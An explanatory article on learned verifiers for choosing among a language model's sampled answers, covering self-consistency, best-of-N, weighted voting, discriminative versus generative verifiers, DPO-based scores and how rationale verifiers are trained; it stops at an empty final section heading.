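# Generative and discriminative verifiers for choosing among a language model's answers

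## Picking one answer out of many with a learned verifier

A verifier, in research on large language models, is a trained model that scores a proposed solution to a problem for correctness without seeing the reference answer. Its main use is selection. A language model can produce many different solutions to one problem, some right and some wrong, and the verifier's scores determine which of them to keep. The model that produces the solutions is the solver. (Papers also call it the generator or the policy, and they often call the verifier a reward model.)

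Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems.

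To write, the model picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole output is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same output every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draws more or less varied, so the same problem yields a different solution on each run. In a maths solution an early slip usually spoils everything after it, but one run may slip where the next does not.

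Most of the research uses problems whose final answer a program can compare with a reference answer. Four test sets recur:

- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has much harder problems from high-school competitions, and many papers test on a fixed subset of 500.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest with whole-number answers.
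- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### Having a right answer and finding it

Suppose the solver reaches the right answer to some problem in a share $p$ of its samples. All of $N$ independent samples miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

This is the upper limit for any verifier, since a verifier can't choose a right answer that the solver never produced. For a whole test set, researchers average it over the problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper on code generation, shows that estimating $p$ from a handful of samples and putting the estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers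 it. Researchers usually avoid this bias by drawing a larger pool of $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that $N$ samples picked from the pool without replacement include a correct one, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{N}/\binom{n}{N}$.

Now suppose the right answer to a problem appears in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer appears in 40%, and the remaining 30% are spread over other wrong answers. With eight samples, the chance that at least one is right (pass@8) is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%, so the difficulty is identifying the right answer among them.

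The simplest way to choose an answer uses no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling many solutions and keeping the most frequent final answer. The idea is that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistakes lead to different answers. This often improves accuracy. On GSM8K, taking 40 samples from PaLM-540B (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) raised accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, with no extra training.

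Majority voting does not work when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. In the 30%/40% example, the right answer gets more votes than the common wrong one in about 29% of batches of eight, and the two tie in another 16%. With 100 samples the right answer comes out ahead in roughly one batch in ten, and with 1,000 samples in fewer than one in ten thousand. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that as samples accumulate, majority voting settles on whichever answer the solver is most likely to give, right or wrong, counting every line of reasoning that leads to it. On this problem, more sampling therefore drives pass@N towards 100% and the accuracy of self-consistency towards zero, which leaves room for a verifier to do better.

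The same gap shows up on real test sets. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the share of problems with at least one right sample kept growing as the number of samples increased across four orders of magnitude. When a program can check the result, all of that growth is usable. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from fixing 15.9% of the issues with one sample to 56% with 250. Without such a check, majority voting and the learned reward models of the time both levelled off beyond several hundred samples, so closing the gap evidently requires a better verifier than those reward models.

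### Best-of-N

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the GSM8K dataset because models at the time, including GPT-3, were surprisingly bad at school arithmetic word problems. They trained a verifier because a naive extrapolation suggested that fine-tuning alone would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

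They first fine-tuned a solver for only two passes over the training problems, because longer training made its samples too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and gave each solution an outcome label, which marks the whole solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This method is called best-of-N, where $N$ is the number of solutions sampled.

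With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver answering once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to making the model about 30 times larger. With small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit. The labels were also imperfect, because a solution could reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct.

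Best-of-N also has a weakness that self-consistency lacks, which is that a single wrong solution with a very high score can determine the answer. Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting such a solution as well as the chance of getting a right one. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy improve up to about 400 samples per problem and then decline. Taking a vote among several top-scored solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and around 30 with 3,200.

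### Ranking solutions and classifying them

A verifier's accuracy at labeling solutions right or wrong can be a badly misleading measure of how well it selects among them. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and exactly one is correct. A verifier that labels all ten wrong is 90% accurate, but its labels give no reason to prefer any solution, and a random pick finds the correct one only a tenth of the time. Now suppose another verifier gives the correct solution a score of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3 or less. If a score above 0.5 counts as "right", this verifier also labels all ten wrong and is 90% accurate, but best-of-N selects the correct solution every time because it has the highest score.

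The opposite failure is also possible. If a verifier gives the correct solution 0.98, one wrong solution 0.99 and the other eight wrong solutions 0.01, it labels nine of the ten correctly, the same 90% as before, but best-of-N picks a wrong answer.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores among solutions to the same problem. Halving every score doesn't change the choice, though it can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. Scoring solutions to easy problems above solutions to hard ones doesn't help best-of-N either, though it can make a verifier look good when a researcher pools all the solutions in a test set. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, therefore report both best-of-N performance and accuracy at a fixed threshold, and treat best-of-N as the main measure. They note that the two are correlated, which is true in practice but not guaranteed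 in any particular case.

### Letting the scores vote

Voting and scoring fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Weighted self-consistency adds up the verifier's scores for each final answer and keeps the answer with the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th solution, $a_i$ its final answer and $r(s_i)$ its score. If every score is the same, this is plain self-consistency.

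In the 30%/40% example, suppose right solutions score 0.8 on average and solutions with the popular wrong answer score 0.5. Over many samples, the right answer gains an average of $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ per sample and the wrong one $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, so the right answer wins. If right solutions averaged 0.6, the right answer would gain only 0.18 and lose. Wu and colleagues prove that the method converges on the answer with the largest such product, and remark informally that any verifier better than random raises the limit above that of plain voting. That is a reasonable expectation over a whole test set, but a better-than-random verifier may not be enough on a single problem. In this example, right solutions must score, on average, more than a third higher than solutions with the popular wrong answer.

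The size of the scores now matters as well as their order. The verifier in the earlier example gave the one correct solution 0.4 and the others at most 0.3. If three wrong solutions share an answer and score 0.3 each, that answer totals 0.9 and wins, although best-of-N would have chosen the correct solution.

In an early test of combining voting with a verifier, *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a small classifier to score 100 solutions per GSM8K problem. With OpenAI's davinci as the solver, voting got 21.3% of problems right, the verifier alone 27.0%, and the two together 30.6%. With the much stronger code-davinci-002, voting beat the verifier alone, 80.0% to 65.9%, and the two together got 82.3%.

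Three years later, the same pattern held with far stronger solvers and harder problems. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

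| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |

On both AIME papers, best-of-N did worse than simply counting votes (self-consistency), by about four and six points, but weighting the votes by the same verifier scores improved on the simple count by about two points. Most of the gain over a single sample came from the voting, so comparing a verifier with self-consistency is more informative than comparing it with a single sample.

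Both kinds of voting need final answers that a program can match. Proofs and essays don't have such answers, so only best-of-N can be used for them.

### A number or a written check

More informative training labels can improve the verifier's scores. Annotators can mark each step of a solution (process labels) instead of giving the whole solution one mark (an outcome label). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter solver and weighted voting over 96 samples. The error rate on final answers was only slightly lower with process labels (14.1%) than with outcome labels (14.8%). Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) then collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and found a clear advantage for process labels on MATH, whose problems are harder than GSM8K's. Their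 verifier selected a correct solution for 78% of the problems in a representative subset. The two results need not conflict, because the studies differed greatly in their problems and amount of labelling.

The verifiers described so far are discriminative. Each is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier or ranker, which reads a solution in a single pass and outputs one number without writing any text. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was often relying on fairly coarse cues to tell good solutions from bad, rather than checking the work thoroughly.

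Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained rationale verifiers, which check a solution in writing and then answer "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the score. One of their GSM8K examples concerns a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. One service costs $10, and two others cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking them together. The candidate solution treats $10 as the price of both, so it counts $8 for the pair instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The rationale verifier worked out the price of the pair and found the error, and its score, averaged over many written checks, was 0.0015.

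That is a single example, chosen to illustrate the method, so it gives little evidence of how often written checking helps. Written checking also takes a lot of computation, because a check can be as long as the solution it examines. The same computation could generate more samples, which, judging by the AIME figures above, help a good deal even when the answer is chosen by vote alone. Whether a verifier should output a number or write out its checking depends on how much more accurate the written check is, on which problems, and on what else the same computation could achieve.

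## A classifier's score and the probability of the word "Yes"

A language model computes next-token probabilities in two stages. A large neural network, the backbone, reads the text and produces a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden representation, $h$. The model also stores a list of the same length for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the output weights $U_v$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, $z_v = \langle U_v, h\rangle$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

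$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

A discriminative verifier and a direct generative verifier (which answers "Yes" or "No" without first writing out a check) can use the same backbone. They differ mostly in how they compute a score from $h$.

### Two losses for a classifier

A discriminative verifier needs only one logit per solution. Montgomery and colleagues removed the output weights from their 1.5-billion-parameter model and put in a new head, a small set of fresh weights that maps $h$ to a single number. Zhang and colleagues kept the vocabulary and used the logit of one special token, $z_{cls}$. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, their score is

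$$r(x,y) = \sigma(z_{cls}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{cls}}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the score can serve as an estimate of the probability that $y$ is correct. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)\sim D_{\text{correct}}}\big[\log r(x,y^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^-)\sim D_{\text{incorrect}}}\big[\log\big(1-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

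Here $y^+$ is a correct solution from the set $D_{\text{correct}}$, $y^-$ is an incorrect one from $D_{\text{incorrect}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. A correct solution with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. The discriminative verifier scored the incorrect solution to the cable-bill problem at 0.999, which would have added 6.9 to the loss if that solution had been a training example.

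The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who modelled paired comparisons in 1952. It uses pairs of a better and a worse solution to the same problem:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

In this formula $r$ is the raw logit, and $\sigma$ of the difference is the estimated probability that $y^+$ is the better of the two. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the logits. Suppose a verifier gives the right solution a logit of 5 and the wrong one a logit of 3. As probabilities these are 0.993 and 0.953, and the two solutions together add about 3.1 to the cross-entropy loss, nearly all of it from the wrong one. If both logits drop by 4, to 1 and −1, the cross-entropy falls to 0.63. In both cases the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13 and best-of-N picks the right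 solution.

The ranking loss suits best-of-N better than cross-entropy, because cross-entropy also falls when a verifier merely learns which problems are easy. However, the scores of a verifier trained with the ranking loss no longer estimate the probability that a solution is right.

Montgomery and colleagues trained the small verifier behind the AIME results above with the ranking loss. They collected one solution from each of ten models for each of 32,000 maths problems. They threw out problems whose ten solutions were all correct or all incorrect, since these gave no pair to compare, and trained for a single pass on 11,420 groups of solutions. Instead of sampling pairs, they compared every correct solution in a batch with every incorrect one. They also added a small penalty on the squared scores to keep them centred near zero. The ranking loss alone would let the scores drift, because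 it doesn't change when they all shift by the same amount.

### Asking for one word

The direct generative verifier needs no new head and no new loss. Zhang and colleagues append a fixed question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", to each problem and solution, and fine-tune the model to continue with the right word:

$$D_{\text{Direct}} = \{(x, y^+, I),\ \text{"Yes"}\} \cup \{(x, y^-, I),\ \text{"No"}\}$$

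The loss is the ordinary one for next-token prediction, which here comes to $-\log p(\text{Yes})$ for each right solution and $-\log p(\text{No})$ for each wrong one. The score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{Direct}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The verifier ranks solutions by the probability it assigns to "Yes", so it doesn't have to write the word. Ranking them by a written "Yes" or "No" would leave many tied.

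### How different the two scores are

The following derivation is not a result from Zhang and colleagues, though it takes only a few lines from their definitions. Suppose that after the question, every token except "Yes" and "No" has a probability of practically zero. The softmax then has only two terms:

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})}} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})$$

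This is the classifier's formula with $z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$ in place of $z_{cls}$. Since $p(\text{No}) = 1-p(\text{Yes})$, the next-token loss is also the binary cross-entropy loss. And because each logit is a product of output weights and hidden representation, the difference can be written

$$z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}} = \langle U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}},\, h\rangle$$

So the direct generative verifier is itself a logistic classifier, whose head is the difference between the output weights of two words.

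Assuming that only "Yes" and "No" have any probability does little harm in a fine-tuned model. If the other tokens have a total probability of $m$, the score becomes $(1-m)\,\sigma(z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}})$, and fine-tuning pushes $m$ towards zero because every training example continues with "Yes" or "No". Without fine-tuning, $m$ can be large and can vary enough between solutions to change their ranking.

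*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same algebra for a model that reads two responses and answers "A" or "B" to name the better one. The loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, which has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss.

Some differences remain. A new head starts from values unrelated to correctness, and the logit of a special token presumably does too. The output weights of "Yes" and "No" were pre-trained on text in which people ask and answer questions, so they probably start out with useful values. The question $I$ may also help, since the backbone produces $h$ just where an answer should follow. Both advantages should fade with enough training, because fine-tuning changes the backbone as well as the output weights. Zhang and colleagues had plenty of training data, with up to 32 labelled solutions for each of about 7,200 GSM8K problems. The lasting difference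 is that a generative verifier can still write text, so it can learn to write out a check before it answers.

### What Zhang and colleagues measured

Their measurements from August 2024, on Google's small Gemma models, are consistent with the algebra. Across their tasks, the direct generative verifier did only slightly better than the discriminative one, or about the same. The small advantage may come from extra training, because by default they also trained their generative verifiers to write correct solutions, which improved verification. The discriminative verifier had no such training.

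A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is, so the tuning matters here. For every Gemma verifier they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out problems. The classifier got the widest search:

| Verifier | Settings tried | Settings chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 6 learning rates, 3 weight decays, 4 dropout rates | learning rate $10^{-7}$, no dropout |
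| Generative | a sweep of learning rates | usually $2\times10^{-6}$, with weight decay 0.01 and no dropout |
| DPO | 4 learning rates, 5 values of $\beta$ | learning rate $10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.1$ |

(The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Weight decay and dropout are two ways to limit overfitting. The DPO verifier and its constant $\beta$ come up next.)

Neglect is therefore unlikely to explain the classifier's results. But its best learning rate was the lowest one in the search, so an even lower rate might have closed the small gap.

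### Scoring a solution by its own probability

Another kind of verifier also takes its score from token probabilities, but from the tokens of the solution itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It puts the following score into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

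Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes $y$ in answer to $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. A DPO verifier thus scores a solution by how likely the model is to write it, while a direct generative verifier scores it by how likely the model is to write "Yes" after reading it.

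Zhang and colleagues selected answers better when they dropped the frozen copy and used $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ alone. Even then, their DPO verifiers did worse than both the classifier and the direct generative verifier.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a theory of why. They compare a linear head with the DPO score, using the same model, data and Bradley-Terry loss for both, and ask how one training step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the analysis tractable they hold the backbone fixed. For the linear head the change is

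$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the pair is further from the right order. The score of $\bar y$ goes up if its hidden representation resembles that of the better response more than that of the worse one. Hidden representations encode much of a text's meaning, so a lesson from one wording can carry over to another.

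The change in the DPO score is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from $\bar y$ and one from a training response. Each term includes a coefficient that is positive when the two tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially when either would fit in the other's place. Probabilities must add up to one, so making "sure" more likely at some point in a sentence makes "certainly" less likely there. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the better response.

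Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the backbone is fixed, training a DPO verifier doesn't change the output weights of tokens that never appeared as training responses. Its accuracy on those tokens therefore stays at chance (50%) throughout training. A linear head can still rank unseen tokens correctly if their hidden representations are well separated.

Their experiments drop these simplifications and train all the parameters. In one experiment, four small models were trained to prefer agreement with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") over disagreement. Both kinds of verifier ranked every pair correctly on the original wordings. On paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly", the linear heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the DPO scores ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far below chance, so training had reversed the ranking.

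A broader test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy at picking the better of two responses. UltraFeedback is a general chat dataset, and RewardMATH consists of maths solutions. "Reworded" means that the wording changed but the kind of task stayed the same. For UltraFeedback, these changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | DPO score |
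|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | other domain (maths, code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | other domain (chat, code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues' theory accounts for the "reworded" rows, but they don't explain why the DPO score led by ten points when verifiers trained on chat judged maths and code. Best-of-N on new problems of a familiar kind looks more like rewording than a change of domain, so the theory fits the weak DPO results in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but nobody has shown that it correctly explains them.

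They also show that a model can learn to verify answers through its own probabilities without learning to write correct ones. This is evidence against the rival explanation that a DPO verifier does badly because it has to learn both. They trained verifiers to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. The DPO verifier reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly above the linear head's 98.0%, but the same model failed to write a single correct route.

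The direct generative verifier falls on the classifier's side of this divide. Razin and colleagues derive its training step too, and find that it depends on responses mainly through their hidden representations. Their general formula leaves room for one oddity, since resemblance to a wrong response can sometimes raise a score. If only "Yes" and "No" carry probability, the oddity disappears, and the formula simplifies to

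$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx 2\eta\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,\big[(1-p^+)\langle \bar h, h^+\rangle - p^-\langle \bar h, h^-\rangle\big]$$

where $\bar p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the three responses and $\bar h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ their hidden representations. (This simplification, like the sigmoid identity, is an addition to the published derivation.) Apart from the factor of 2, which arises because the weights of two words move instead of one head, this is the training step of a logistic classifier. In the experiment with paraphrased agreement, the direct generative verifiers were perfect as well.

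### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that is prompted to verify answers but has not been trained for that task. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge in their maths tests. They prompted it to act as a maths teacher, grade the solution step by step, and finish with "Yes" or "No". They sampled 32 checks for each solution and took the majority verdict.

A judge can also skip the written check and give its probability of "Yes" directly. It is then identical to a direct generative verifier before fine-tuning, and its head $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ comes only from pre-training and any general instruction training.

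Zhang and colleagues found that their trained rationale verifiers, built on Gemma models, beat the Gemini judge, although Gemini was the more capable model. That result depends on the choice of judge. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, *GRAM* lists scores of 64.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge and 86.0% for GPT-4. The 8-billion-parameter generative model that Wang and colleagues trained as a baseline scored 80.0%.

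### Comparisons on preference data

Many reward models learn from preference data, in which each example is a pair of responses and a label showing which is better. Two papers from overlapping groups of researchers, led by Chenglong Wang at Northeastern University in Shenyang, compare classifiers with generative models on such data.

For *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier and a generative baseline from the same Llama models, on the same 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The classifier used the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative baseline received both responses in one prompt and predicted "A" or "B", with no rationale in training or in use. The figures are again percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

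| Model | Unified-Feedback, held out | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B classifier | 69.3 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| 8B generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| 3B classifier | 68.3 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| 3B generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 71.1 |

The generative model scored about six points higher than the classifier on RewardBench at both sizes, though the classifier was better on data like its training set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking loss gives such a strong signal that a capable model overfits, while predicting a label from a long prompt with two responses is harder and forces the model to learn something more general.

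That may be right, but the two kinds of model also take different inputs. The classifier scores each response alone, while the generative model takes both responses and computes its logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ from a single hidden representation of the pair, so it can compare them point by point. This also limits the similarity to the Bradley-Terry loss, which assumes that each response has its own score. The six points could come from the paired input, from predicting a word, or from both, so they are weak evidence about Zhang and colleagues' direct generative verifier, which takes one solution at a time, as a classifier does.

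A model that compares pairs also needs a second response before it can score a single one. Wang and colleagues have a language model write the second response, run the comparison in both orders, and average the two probabilities that the response being scored wins. Averaging offsets any tendency to favour whichever response comes first.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) then tested whether a model that ranks responses better also provides better rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The algorithm in these experiments subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order.

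Generative models again ranked pairs much better than classifiers did, but they had little advantage as a source of rewards. A model trained with a 3-billion-parameter generative reward model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, compared with 30.5% for one trained with a classifier of the same size. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the classifier gave slightly better results on maths (42.0% against 41.2%) and on two of the other three tests.

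Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between comparing responses and scoring them. When the generative model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its verdict often collapses, presumably to nearly 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already named a winner and the next word is hardly in doubt. A narrow win then gets almost the same reward as a clear one. When they replaced the probability with a count of how many other responses each one beat, the AlpacaEval2 score with the 3-billion-parameter generative model rose from 31.4% to 36.4%. The ranking evidently contained useful information that was missing from the probability, though a classifier's reward might also improve if it were based on rank.

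Unlike the *GRAM* comparison, this one involved rationales. The generative models learned from human-written explanations of each preference, while the classifiers got only the labels, so the advantage in ranking may come from the extra data as much as from the kind of model. Reasoning did not consistently make the generative models a better source of rewards. On AlpacaEval2, a variant that gave its verdict without reasoning beat the classifier by 1.9 points at both sizes, while the version with reasoning beat it by 0.9 points at one size and 2.6 at the other.

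## Training a verifier to write out its checking

Training a rationale verifier requires written checks as well as solutions marked right or wrong. People can write these checks, but that is slow and expensive, and it becomes more difficult as the problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model write the checks for GSM8K and a program write them for two simpler tasks.

Each training example starts with a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the instruction "Let's verify step by step" ($I_{\text{CoT}}$). The model learns to continue with a rationale $v$, the same question $I$ that the direct generative verifier answers, and the verdict:

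$$D_{\text{CoT}} = \{(x, y^+, I_{\text{CoT}}),\ (v, I, \text{"Yes"})\} \cup \{(x, y^-, I_{\text{CoT}}),\ (v, I, \text{"No"})\}$$

The training still uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss, but the loss now covers the whole continuation, including the rationale and the verdict. If a rationale has 200 tokens, the verdict is one token among more than 200, so nearly all of the training goes into learning to write the rationale.

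To score a new solution, the verifier samples a rationale and then computes the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

A different rationale gives a different score, so Zhang and colleagues usually average the scores from 32 of them.

### How Gemini wrote the checks for GSM8K

The recipe has six steps:

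1. Sample 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
2. For each problem, keep at most 16 right solutions and 16 wrong ones, picked at random.
3. Show Gemini 1.0 Pro each of these solutions together with a reference solution, which is another solution that reaches the right answer. Ask it to grade the first one step by step, as a maths teacher would, and to finish with "Yes" or "No".
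4. Discard every rationale whose verdict disagrees with the label.
5. Discard all the rationales for a solution unless more than half of those Gemini wrote for it agreed with the label.
6. Fine-tune a Gemma model on the remaining rationales, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and leave the reference solution out.

The model is given a reference solution because filtering rationales by verdict is a weak test. If a model can't check solutions and answers "Yes" or "No" at random, about half its verdicts will be right, so about half its rationales will pass the filter even though all of them are worthless. With a correct solution beside the one it is grading, the model can compare the two and find where they differ. A person doesn't have to write the reference, since any sampled solution with the right final answer will do.

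The majority rule in step 5 deals with bad labels. Suppose a solution is correct, but the answer-checking program doesn't recognise the form of its answer and labels it wrong. If Gemini writes eight rationales and seven of them end in "Yes", filtering by verdict alone would discard those seven and keep the one that found a nonexistent error. Likewise, if a solution reaches the right number through bad reasoning, filtering by verdict alone would keep only the rationales that missed the mistake. In both cases most of the rationales disagree with the label, so the majority rule removes the solution altogether.

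Leaving out the reference in step 6 makes training match later use, when no correct solution is available. It also leads the verifier to partly solve the problem again as it checks. The prompt in step 3 calls the reference the "Expected Answer", and Gemini's rationales often refer to it. The trained verifier doesn't see the reference, but it still writes lines that begin "Expected Answer" and fills them in with its own working.

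Zhang and colleagues found that giving Gemini the reference solution significantly improved the trained verifier. So did training on several rationales per solution instead of one, which raised both accuracy at a fixed threshold and best-of-N performance for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They suspect that the errors in different rationales partly cancel out, so the model is less likely to learn any one error. Raising the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32 also helped.

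### Checks written by a program

Model-written rationales contain mistakes even after filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested how well written checking could work without these mistakes by using two tasks simple enough for a program to write perfect rationales.

In last-letter concatenation, the solver joins the last letters of a list of words, so "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa". The program's rationale first checks whether the answer has as many letters as there are words. It then goes through the words one at a time, spelled out with spaces, and checks, for example, whether "b" is the last letter of "J a c o b". Spelling the words out presumably helps because a language model receives a common word as one or two tokens, not as separate letters.

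In word sorting, the solver puts a list of words into alphabetical order. In its rationale, the verifier checks whether the answer contains the same words as the question, and then whether each neighbouring pair is in order. For the answer "apple, courage, cell", the first pair passes and the second fails, so the verdict is "No".

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, as both the solver and the starting point for the verifier. After removing duplicates, they had about 50,000 training examples for the letter task and 100,000 for sorting, all with lists of two to four words. They tested on longer lists, with six words for the letter task and five for sorting.

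### The cable bill, step by step

The cable-bill example shows a rationale for a GSM8K problem. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each" in the price of the two bundled services. Checking only the arithmetic would not reveal this mistake, because each calculation is correct: 80% of $10 is $8, $10 plus $8 is $18, and $60 minus $18 is $42.

The rationale verifier goes through the solution in five steps. It accepts the $60 for cable and the $10 for the first streaming service. At the third step, it corrects the cost of the other two services to $20 before the discount and $16 after. It then uses the corrected cost to get $26 for all three services and a saving of $34, and ends with "No".

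The rationale verifier's score of 0.0015 is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales. Those probabilities add up to only 0.048, so the probability of "Yes" must have been below 5% for every rationale.

Other examples are less decisive. In one, a woman spends four hours writing a song, two recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The solution divides 90 by 7.5, mixing minutes with hours, and gets 12% instead of 20%. The classifier scored this solution 0.84 and the rationale verifier scored it 0.25, so some of the written checks must have leaned towards accepting it.

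### How much the written checks helped

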